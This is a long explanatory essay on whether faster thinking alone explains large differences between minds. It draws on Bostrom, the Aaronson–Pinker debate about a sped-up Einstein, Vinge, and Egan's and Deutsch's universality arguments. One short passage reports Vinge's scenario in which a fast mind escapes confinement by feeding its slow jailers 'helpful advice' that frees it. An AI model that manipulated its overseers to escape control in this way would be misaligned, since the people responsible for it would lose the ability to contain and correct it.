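# Faster thinking and new ideas: how far speed alone explains large differences between minds

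## What "just faster" means

The time needed to reach a result can differ by factors of thousands or millions between people, between people and computers, and between older and newer computer programs. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why. On one account, the faster mind takes the same steps at a higher rate, and the slower one would reach the same result if it had enough time. On the other, the largest gaps come from new methods, which reduce the number of steps by more than any realistic increase in speed could match. Much of the writing on the question concerns machine minds, because electronic parts switch millions of times faster than nerve cells, and that ratio can seem to show how far such minds would outdo ours.

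A long sum shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose someone adds the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion (10¹²) one by one, at one addition a second, which is fast given that the running total grows to 24 digits. The job takes 10¹² seconds, or about 31,700 years. Someone a million times faster needs about 11.6 days. A person of ordinary speed can finish in about a minute if they know that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. (The first and last numbers add up to n+1, as do the second and second-to-last, and there are n/2 such pairs.) This person multiplies a trillion by a trillion and one, then halves the product to get 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000.

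Matching that minute by plain adding would mean doing 10¹² additions in 60 seconds. That takes a speed-up of 10¹²/60, or about 17 billion, which is nearly 17,000 times what the millionfold adder has. The speed-up needed depends on the length of the sum. The formula saves a few seconds at most for the numbers from 1 to 10, but matching it for the numbers up to 10¹⁵ would take a speed-up roughly a thousand times larger than 17 billion.

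### Steps, and steps per second

A *speed-up factor* is the number of times less time the same work takes: a thousandfold speed-up turns 1,000 hours into one. A *method* is the procedure, concept or representation by which someone solves a problem, as distinct from how fast they carry out its steps. One-by-one addition and the pairing formula are two methods for the same problem. The time to a result then depends on both:

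time to a result = (steps the method needs) ÷ (steps per second)

When two thinkers differ in both speed and the number of steps they need, the two ratios multiply. A person who works ten times faster with a method that needs a hundredth of the steps finishes in a thousandth of the time. In the long sum, the fast adder differs from the slow adder only in taking a million times as many steps per second. The formula user works at the same speed as the slow adder but needs about 60 steps instead of 10¹², if a minute of multiplying counts as sixty one-second steps.

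Computer engineers use a more detailed version of this equation. *The Performance Equation*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, gives a program's running time as the number of instructions, times the average number of clock ticks per instruction, times the length of a tick. A billion instructions at an average of 3.7 ticks each, on a processor with two billion ticks a second, take 1.85 seconds. A better algorithm lowers the instruction count, while better circuits mostly improve the other two factors. But changing one factor can affect another. In one worked example, a redesign reduces the ticks needed for the slowest instructions, which lowers the average to 3.5, but the new circuitry requires a slower clock, so the net gain is under half a percent. A mind might face the same tradeoff if steps that accomplish more also take longer.

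"Steps per second" can rise through higher serial speed or more parallel thinking. *Serial speed* is how fast one step of thought follows another when each step needs the result of the last. *Parallel thinking* is many lines of thought running at the same time, in many minds or in many copies of one. *Compute* is the total number of calculating steps used on a task, whether they run in sequence or in parallel.

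The long sum happens to suit parallel work well. Half a trillion people could each add two of the numbers, then half of those people could add the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves how many numbers are left, so 40 rounds are enough. At a second a round, ignoring the time it takes to pass results along, the crowd finishes in 40 seconds.

| Who does the sum | Steps in total | Steps per second, each person | People at work | Time |
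|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person adding | 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 31,700 years |
| One person adding, a million times faster | 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 1 | 11.6 days |
| A crowd adding in pairs | 10¹² | 1 | up to 500 billion | 40 seconds |
| One person with the formula | about 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 minute |

The crowd is faster than the formula but uses about 17 billion times as much compute. No crowd adding in pairs can finish in less than forty seconds, because each round has to wait for the one before. Beyond that point, adding more people doesn't help, and only higher serial speed or another method reduces the time. Most intellectual work is much harder to divide up than a sum.

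### Two questions that are easy to confuse

What a mind would achieve if its steps came a million times faster is a different question from what produced an existing gap between minds, and answering one does not settle the other. An existing gap could come from faster steps, more steps at once, or a better method that takes fewer steps. An engineer sped up a millionfold might produce an enormous amount of work, and it could still be true that today's engineers outdo those of the Middle Ages almost entirely because of the methods they learned.

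Finishing times alone cannot explain a gap. If a correct sum arrives after a minute, the recipient cannot tell whether it came from a 17-billion-fold adder, a crowd working a little slowly, or one person with a formula. Changing the task would show which it was. Given a trillion unrelated numbers, such as the totals on a trillion shop receipts, the fast adder finishes as before and the formula is useless. Given the whole numbers up to 10¹⁵, the fast adder takes a thousand times as long and the formula user a few seconds more. Speed has the real advantage of helping with anything that consists of steps, not just the problems that fit a particular method, and a comparison on one well-chosen sum hides this.

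Minds spend much of their time waiting for the world, so the effect of speeding one up depends partly on whether its environment speeds up too. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats a mind as an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, only faster. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each decision but has less time to reason about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason longer about each piece of information and so makes better decisions, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can extract from a limited amount of information. He also asks whether, of two programs that give identical responses to identical inputs, the faster one is more intelligent, and he finds no easy way to separate speed from intelligence.

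Other writers distinguish speed from intelligence more confidently. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, denies that speed alone brings intelligence. He grants that faster computers have helped artificial intelligence by letting programs learn sooner and from more data, but holds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not be able to shorten. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. It would, but the higher score may only reflect finishing more questions. Yampolskiy himself distinguishes speed from ability when he discusses systems that improve themselves. He argues that better hardware will mostly make such a system faster, and that only novel algorithms can make it better at improving itself.

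In the equation, the claim that minds differ only in degree attributes the large differences to the steps per second, while the opposing claim attributes them to the number of steps. The two are hard to tell apart because finding a method also takes steps. If an ordinary person would need an eight-hour day of doodling to find the pairing trick, someone a million times faster would find it in about three hundredths of a second and have the sum a fraction of a millisecond later. So a defender of speed need not imagine a fast mind that keeps adding for 11.6 days, but does have to show that the steps to a new method are few enough for a realistic speed-up to cover them. The critic has to show that, for the discoveries that matter, there are often too many steps, because a thinker without the right concept would have too large a space to search. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many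 steps a discovery takes and how many steps per second a mind could perform.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguished three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

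Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence correspond roughly to serial speed, parallel thinking and method. The match is close for speed, looser for collectives, because a group can also improve through better organisation without adding members, and loosest for quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. The equation can express this only by treating such a task as one that human methods could finish in some enormous number of steps. It is disputed whether a human mind could finish every such task in a finite number of steps. Bostrom's claim that each form could in time lead to the others is also disputed.

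*Superintelligence 5* also compares speed with numbers of people, using the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. Someone running at ten times normal speed should find it about ten times sooner, provided the web pages load fast enough. Ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. In general, a fast mind can imitate a group by doing each member's share in turn, but the reverse isn't possible when each step depends on the last. The notes include one exception, that members of a group often bring different knowledge and approaches, and the reply that a single fast mind could try varied approaches at different times. That reply works only if the fast mind can think of those approaches, which brings back the question of where methods come from.

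### How large a speed-up could be

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, though only if the thesis needs no laboratory work. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds if the emulation never rests, since a thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours.

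Bostrom also describes how the outside world would look to a mind at 10,000 times human speed. A friend drops a teacup, and the cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little too long, because a fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter. The example still illustrates Hutter's point that a mind that has sped up alone must wait for almost everything outside it.

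The case for taking large speedups seriously rests on how fast the components of brains and computers run. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's book that puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 signals a second and the rate of a modern processor at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. At the neuron's rate, anything a brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. Brains compensate with massive parallelism, but that doesn't help when a computation needs a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

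Signals in the brain are also slow, travelling along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom uses this difference to work out how large a mind can be and still function as a single unit. If a signal must cross the brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain has to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. *Scales*, the economist Robin Hanson's chapter on the speeds of emulated minds, makes a more conservative comparison between nerve signals, at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and signals on today's circuit boards, at about half the speed of light. The ratio is between 1.25 million and 300 million. Hanson also argues that, because brains are highly parallel, the cost of running an emulation should rise nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range.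 Within that range, a mind running a thousand times faster than normal would cost about as much per hour as a thousand copies at normal speed, so buyers would pay almost nothing extra for the serial speed.

One processor cycle does much less than one firing of a neuron, so the ratio between their speeds doesn't directly tell us how much faster a machine mind could be. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for this by supposing that each neural signal requires a thousand transistor operations in strict sequence. If neurons fire at most a hundred times a second and transistors switch billions of times a second, that still leaves a 10,000-fold advantage. The supplement presents the thousand as a generous allowance, not an estimate of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would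 take, and concedes that scientists have no agreed figure for how much computation goes into a neuron's "decision" to fire. The argument shows that known hardware leaves room for very large speed-ups, but not that anyone could build a mind that achieves them, or how much hardware it would need.

We also can't count on the ratio growing by itself. Transistors became faster as they shrank until about 2005, when, according to the University of Minnesota Duluth, processors running at their highest possible clock speeds began to produce more heat than air cooling could remove. At the cautious factor of 10,000, the person adding the numbers up to a trillion would finish in a little over three years. At Bostrom's full ratio of ten million, it would take about 28 hours, which is still about 1,700 times as long as a person thinking at ordinary speed would need with the formula.

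## Thought experiments about speeded-up minds

Nobody can yet run a human brain at ten times its normal speed, so scientists and philosophers have had to imagine what such a mind would do. They reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they imagine different minds in different surroundings. The fullest debate was between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker in June and July 2022.

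### Einstein a thousand times faster

The two men started from a disagreement about language models. Pinker had written an essay doubting that larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, would lead to "general intelligence", a term he considers meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is clever under one set of basketball rules can be stupid under another, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He thinks engineers will keep building better gadgets but will never build an all-purpose superintelligence.

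Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admits that he has no principled definition of superintelligence, but he offers the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, while thinking a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. At that speed, a year of Einstein's thinking would take just under nine hours, and the ten years that separated the two theories would take less than four days. After one calendar year, the machine would have had whatever thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his mental peak.

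Such a machine could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody knows that brain's detailed structure, but Aaronson only wants to show that such a machine is possible. He puts the simulated Einstein in a comfortable simulated study and lets him talk with living physicists and propose experiments to them, though if a colleague took a week to reply, Einstein would wait 19 years by his own clock. Aaronson then adds simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen, and of Pinker himself. All of them are equally fast and can talk with thousands of copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. He expects this group to become the leading intellectual force on earth very quickly, leaving ordinary people little to do except understand and apply its results.

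Einstein's brain existed, so a physical system with his abilities is possible. On the computational theory of mind, thinking is a kind of calculation, so a powerful enough computer could reproduce his thinking. A faster computer could do it in less time, and a speedup of a thousand is well below the 10,000 that the more cautious comparison of neurons with transistors allows. If all this is right, a machine most people would call superintelligent is possible in principle. Aaronson doesn't expect engineers to build one by copying brains. In the comments under his post, he says the only way to reject the conclusion that such a machine is possible is to agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate.

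### Pinker's objections and Aaronson's answer

Pinker doubts that a faster Einstein would be a superintelligence, because he sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms rather than a quantity that Einstein had a lot of. Einstein was far less impressive in quantum physics than in relativity, and in politics he believed only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker would not be impressed by a machine that reached opinions like these in seconds.

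*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, supports him on the general point. It argues that machines are likely to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman performance in others, rather than progress along a single line from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. But Aaronson can accept all of this. As Mateus Araújo observed in the comments, a machine that found both theories of relativity in a couple of hours would be remarkable regardless of its views on politics. The simulated people on Aaronson's list also cover more fields together than any one of them could alone.

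A more serious objection, from Pinker, is that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time a search takes to find a correct one. Another commenter replied that the search would still finish a thousand times sooner. However, a thousandth of an astronomically long time can still be astronomically long. Pinker attributes scientists' success to what this report earlier called method. They explore the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to lie, and he argues that this depends more on the quality of their intelligence than on its speed.

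He adds that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because discovery depends on data from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which faster thinking does not speed up. Theorists also need new results to decide where to look next, so a fast thinker has to wait for guidance as well as confirmation.

Aaronson calls the argument about search a "switcheroo". The machine in his thought experiment simulates Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. He could have imagined a mind better than Einstein at finding shortcuts, but he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

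This answer successfully defends the possibility, because Pinker's calculation applies to someone who tries theories more or less blindly, which Einstein did not do. But it also supports much of Pinker's point, since the shortcuts come from Einstein and not from the speed-up. The real Einstein may still have been ahead of other physicists of 1905 because he had better ideas about where to look.

Some of those ideas took years to form. James Cross, another commenter, recalled that Einstein was 16 when he imagined travelling at the speed of light with a mirror in front of him and asked whether he would see his reflection. Einstein published special relativity ten years later. A simulation that starts in 1904 would already include most of that decade of thought, so "a few hours" covers only the end of the work. Starting when he was 16 would add less than four days at a thousand times normal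 speed, which hardly affects Aaronson's argument. The earlier years matter more for estimating how many steps the discovery took, because most of the steps came before 1904.

Aaronson doesn't estimate how much a thousand years of Einstein's thinking would yield. He concedes that it might not be much more than the historical Einstein produced, but he considers this a radical position and not a sensible default. The answer depends heavily on whether later discoveries take longer. Suppose that general relativity took Einstein ten years. If every later discovery of that size also takes ten years, a millennium yields a hundred, counting general relativity. If each takes twice as long as the one before, it yields six, and if each takes ten times as long, it yields two. People who agree on everything in the simulation can therefore still disagree by a factor of fifty about the number of discoveries.

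Pinker's point about data is harder to judge from this example, because relativity needed unusually little data. Araújo dated the physics behind special relativity to 1862 and estimated that a superintelligence could have found the theory 43 years before Einstein did. He estimated that it could have found general relativity 53 years early, assuming it could work out the necessary geometry by itself. These estimates are probably too generous, because Heinrich Hertz did not produce the waves that the new theory of electromagnetism predicted until the late 1880s, so a physicist in 1862 had much less reason to build on that theory.

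*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) also uses general relativity as a case of discovery from scarce data. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws on Einstein's description of discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. He argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a mechanism for the jump. If he is right about the history, waiting for data did not delay general relativity for long, so Pinker's argument about data fails for this theory. Pinker's argument about the quality of the search would then be stronger, because a thinker with little data relies mostly on good search to narrow down the possibilities.

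### From faster minds to deeper ones

The debate continued in July after Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked about *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on different intelligence tests. Since Pinker defends *g* as a valid measure, she wondered why it shouldn't make sense to imagine a mind with far more of it than any human. Aaronson published Pinker's reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compares *g* to the overall score in a pentathlon, which summarises differences between athletes but doesn't explain how bodies work. He adds that if superintelligence meant very high test scores, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

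He also compares superintelligence to superpowers. Everyone can define what Superman does and would recognise him on sight, but it doesn't follow that some advanced physiology could produce flight, X-ray vision and cold breath together, or that athletes could gain these powers by taking more steroids. We have machines that fly and machines that take X-ray images, but they rely on different technologies.

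Aaronson replies that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it, even if no example can exist. The concept of a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though such a machine is presumably impossible. He also has a good answer to the comparison with Superman. A sceptic in the 19th century could have asked why one device should ever play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations, since these tasks look as unrelated as Superman's powers. Computers do all of them because each reduces to operations on symbols. Nobody has shown that flight and cold breath have a common basis like this, and the two men disagree about whether intelligence is more like computing or more like Superman's powers.

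In the same reply, Aaronson changes the example and asks Pinker to consider a mind that exceeds von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He explicitly excludes mere memory and calculation speed, so in Bostrom's terms he has moved from speed superintelligence to quality superintelligence. The simulation argument cannot show that such a mind is possible, because no brain like it has ever existed to be simulated. Aaronson instead argues from evolution that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy supply all limited the human brain, and that nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded a talent for algebraic number theory. These are good reasons to doubt that humans are near the limit of what is possible, but they give little indication of how far away that limit is.

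### A dog and a mediocre physicist

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) had separated the two kinds of mind almost thirty years earlier. He called a mind like ours at a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for something more. He thought even the weak kind could escape confinement. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" for them that incidentally set the prisoner free. But Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

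Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast to show what speed alone does not provide, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no, but allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were first cleverly rewired.

Dogs learn throughout their lives, but no dog has ever learned algebra, and nothing suggests that more time would have been enough. The speeded-up dog may therefore learn everything a dog can learn and still lack the concepts it would need for algebra. If so, there is at least one pair of minds whose differences no speed-up can remove. Vinge also wants to conclude that some possible mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's, but the example does not establish this. Defenders of the universality claim would answer that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

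In the same essay, Vinge also describes human superiority as a matter of speed. He writes that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, whereas people can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. This speed-up comes from a method, imagining outcomes, that faster nerve cells alone would not have produced. A person can learn to avoid cliffs by imagining a fall, while natural selection could produce the same caution only through many deaths.

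Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the emails that led to the debate, compared humans only with other humans. In the comments under Aaronson's post, he imagined a mediocre, old-fashioned scientist of 1910 who rejects special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Davis expects that if this man thought a thousand times faster, he would write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great breakthrough. Yet Einstein and Max Planck, the physicist who introduced the quantum, were not a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and may not have been more intelligent at all by measures such as IQ. Davis concludes that speed has little to do with genius, and that nobody can be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have produced after general relativity.

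Davis's scientist never changes his mind, and the result depends heavily on this. Real opponents of the atom did change their minds. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued for years that atoms were an unnecessary hypothesis, but he accepted them around 1909, after experiments on gases and on the jittering of particles in liquids. He needed evidence and colleagues who pressed it on him. Davis's scientist might also come round if he could read new results and argue with people who understood them, though at a thousand times normal speed he would wait a very long time for each result. Without new results or colleagues, he would probably spend the extra centuries defending the opinions he already had.

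Another commenter, Douglas Knight, asked why we shouldn't simply say that Planck was worth a thousand ordinary physicists, and added that the physicist Lev Landau had put the number at 10,000. By Landau's estimate, Davis's thousandfold speed-up is ten times too small, and Davis's example no longer shows a difference in kind. But this comparison assumes that an ordinary physicist's time converts into Planck's at a fixed rate, which isn't true if the ordinary physicist would never consider the right idea, however much time he had.

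Davis's step from the mediocre scientist to Einstein also has a gap. If speed multiplies what a mind already does, the mediocre scientist produces more mediocre papers, and Einstein should produce more work like Einstein's. To deny this, Davis has to assume that one person's great discoveries don't increase in proportion to the time available.

In a blog post of March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described a model student who resembles Davis's scientist. The student is already fast and knows all the answers. Wolf was answering a prediction that "a country of Einsteins" in a data centre would compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. On the trends of the time, he expected "yes-men on servers" instead. He made a comparison with the board game Go, where mastering the game is impressive but inventing it is the greater challenge (Fortune, 2025).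 The equivalent in science is to ask a truly original question. Like Davis, Wolf assumes that the student's character stays fixed. That is fair as a description of the models of early 2025, but it doesn't settle what later models can do.

### Einstein's actual years

In *Einstein-Years*, a post on his blog 4gravitons, the theoretical physicist Matt von Hippel supplies the premise that Davis needed. He observes that we have one piece of evidence, the 76 years that Einstein lived. Einstein transformed physics in 1905, again with general relativity, and later posed challenges that deepened other physicists' understanding of quantum mechanics. Then he spent decades looking for a unified theory and, as far as von Hippel knows, made no useful progress.

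Aaronson had specified an Einstein at his peak, so he could blame age for Einstein's less successful later decades. Von Hippel thinks age explains little, since older physicists without dementia are not much worse at thinking than younger ones. In his view, Einstein succeeded because his background, temperament and interests suited the problems of the time. Einstein took other people's mathematics seriously as physics, and each success prepared him for the next. Eventually the work that interested him most was in a direction that wasn't going to succeed. Von Hippel suspects that even the greatest genius would run out of new ideas if given a thousand years.

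Einstein could still make important contributions outside his main project after years of looking for a unified theory. In 1935, at 56, he published the paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that drew attention to quantum entanglement. His career also covers only a small part of the year that Aaronson imagines. A thousandfold speed-up would compress the fifty years from 1905 to his death in 1955 into about 18 days, and we can only guess what he would do in the other eleven months.

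Another commenter under Aaronson's post quoted Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on why a great mind might keep to one path. Composers have a style of thinking, Hofstadter writes, and we admire them partly for it. Mozart did not anticipate Chopin, and if he had jumped to Ravel's style, he would have been stuck in that one. On this view, Mozart would spend a thousand more years writing music in the same style. The comment also quoted an account of the architect Louis Kahn, whose students learned to imitate his principles while Kahn kept adding new ones and dropping old ones. A simulation of Kahn that only repeated his known habits would resemble the students, while a faithful one would keep changing as he did. The result of the thought experiment therefore depends on whether we imagine speeding up a mind or only its style.

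Von Hippel's solution is to replace Einstein with a population. Many physicists working over a hundred years found the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone would not have found in that time. Von Hippel thinks Aaronson's argument would work again if a computer simulated a whole community of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, though this would take much more computing power. Aaronson had already moved toward this view in his reply to Davis, where he regretted that his example made him sound like a believer in the lone genius.

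Unlike one fast Einstein, a population can include people with different training, who can find each other's mistakes and give up on a project that one stubborn person would pursue for centuries. New methods can then come from people who aren't attached to the old ones. But much of what real physicists achieved in the 20th century depended on results from accelerators, and a simulated population would have to wait for its accelerators just as a simulated Einstein would.

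Davis was not persuaded by the sped-up community. He agreed that Jane Austen at a thousand times normal speed might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but he argued that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience, and that the next run need not produce *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*. If all of human history were sped up instead, everything would happen a thousand times sooner, to which he responded, "So what?" The people inside would notice no difference, but a thousand years of science in one year would matter enormously to people outside who received the results. Aaronson then supposed that the simulated Austen wrote a thousand more novels, and that scholars who had never read her judged them as good as hers or better. This assumes that the extra novels would be good, which Davis doubted.

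### What the imagined minds cannot tell us

| Mind at high speed | What stays fixed | New input and critics | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein (Aaronson) | His talent at its peak | Living physicists, who answer slowly | Relativity within days, then a millennium of further ideas |
| A dog (Vinge) | Its wiring | A dog's life | No human insight |
| A mediocre scientist (Davis) | His opinions | None mentioned | Thousands of mediocre papers |
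| Einstein as he was (von Hippel) | His background and interests | The physics of his day | Great work, then a dry well |
| A population of physicists (von Hippel) | No one member's outlook | One another, and newcomers | Continued progress |

The pessimistic results come from imagining minds that cannot change much, while the most secure optimistic result comes from imagining a group whose members can correct and replace each other. Much of each result therefore follows from how the mind is described. Speed will seem useless if the imagined scientist has fixed opinions, and useful if he is a genius permanently at his peak. These thought experiments don't show how often real minds change their concepts when they get more time.

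No one has ever thought for a thousand years, so we don't know whether a person who did would remember the first century, stay interested or stay sane. Aaronson rules these problems out by assuming peak mental condition, while Vinge assumes they would be fatal within weeks of outside time.

Speeding up Einstein looks like an easier route to discovery in hindsight than it would have been at the time. In 1904 he was examining patents in Bern, and someone choosing a physicist to speed up would probably not have picked him. To be reasonably sure of including him, they would have had to speed up many promising young physicists and then recognise the right theory among all the papers. The resources needed for the discovery would include those used to speed up the physicists who failed.

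Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed running the thought experiment for real. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). This test is easier than Aaronson's version, which starts from the physics of 1904. By 1911 Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light, so the training data would contain part of the step to general relativity. The testers would also have to count the compute the system used and the theories it tried because, as with the long sum, the right answer alone would not show how the system had reached it.

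## Whether all minds differ only in speed and memory

If Vinge is right that a dog's mind would not reach human insights however fast it ran, speed alone cannot explain the difference between dogs and humans. That may be the last difference of this kind. According to the *universality claim*, any mind past a certain threshold can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory. If humans are past that threshold, no mind could have ideas that are beyond us in the way ours are beyond dogs, and a superintelligence could exceed us only in speed and memory.

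### Egan's old computer

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan made the claim in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), when asked about the blows that science has dealt to human self-importance since Copernicus. He answers that these blows have a limit, and explains why with an idea from computer science. A computer is *Turing complete* if a small set of basic operations lets it carry out, with enough time and storage, any calculation that any other computer can. The operations can be as simple as reading a symbol, writing one, moving to the next place and choosing the next instruction. Everything a newer machine does breaks down into steps like these, so an old machine can imitate it one step at a time.

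Egan says he could program his 1988 Amiga 500, a home computer, to do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Two gigabytes of memory, a common amount for an iMac of that year, would fill about 2,400 of the Amiga's 880-kilobyte floppies. Egan suspects something similar is true of minds. Aliens with a billion years' head start might think faster and know far more, but he believes that "given enough patience, and a very large notebook", we could follow whatever they told us.

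Egan offers this as a suspicion, and the mathematics does not prove it. Turing completeness concerns calculations, so extending it to minds requires assuming that thinking is a kind of calculation and that understanding something means running the right calculation.

A reader of the interview objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Egan replies that Turing completeness depends on what a machine can be made to do, not on its parts. A pocket calculator and an iMac both contain transistors, but only the iMac will run any program its owner gives it. A schoolchild with pencil and paper can follow an arbitrary list of instructions, but nobody can get an earthworm to do so. This is probably the best reason to think that there is a threshold and that humans have crossed it.

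### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that if the capacity we lack is only speed and memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Deutsch adds "My pencil and I are more clever than I", a remark he attributes to Einstein.

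In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch treats hardware and software separately. He argues that the brain is Turing complete, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Rees could reply that the aliens have a special organ for concepts we cannot form. Deutsch answers that such an organ would still be a piece of brain, which affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. He argues that even someone born without the part of the brain that love requires could feel love with such a device.

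At most, this shows that some future, augmented person could have any ability the aliens have. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it would not preserve the universality of human intelligence. Deutsch's remarks about apes make the difficulty worse. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind. If changes like that count, apes are universal too, and no threshold separates them from humans. He therefore has to distinguish extra speed and memory, which leave a mind's program as it was, from a new program. The artificial organ seems to provide a new program. Deutsch could say that a Turing-complete brain can run that program without the organ, only more slowly, but the person would still have to get the program from somewhere.

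Patel asks whether the claim holds even among people. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults fell into the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks this group is too large for defective hardware to be the explanation. He attributes the difference to software, by which he means what people have learned and want to learn. He says some of his relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to migrate to a very alien place. He says someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic could also learn quantum computing, but would have to learn much of a civilisation first.

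Patel then brings up identical twins who grew up in different adoptive families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he says is as close as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replies that an unknown trait might lead parents to unknowingly treat both twins in a way that affects their scores. Such a trait could exist, but it would have to influence different families consistently and escape every researcher who looked for it, and Deutsch offers no evidence for it. His account of why people differ is much weaker than his argument that brains can run any program.

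Even if Deutsch is right on every point, speed would not explain the large differences between people. He attributes them to knowledge and concepts, which come under method. Two minds can have the same range in principle while one is far ahead because of what it has learned. Another reader of Egan's interview gave the example of two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They ran on the same hardware, but Rybka's rating was about 400 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, Rybka would be expected to score about ten of every eleven points in games between them.

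### Turning quality into time

The universality claim leads to an argument that a quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence. Suppose a superior mind solves a problem and its thinking is a calculation. A person with a list of the steps could carry them out by hand and get the same answer later. Every advantage in quality can then be described as an advantage in time.

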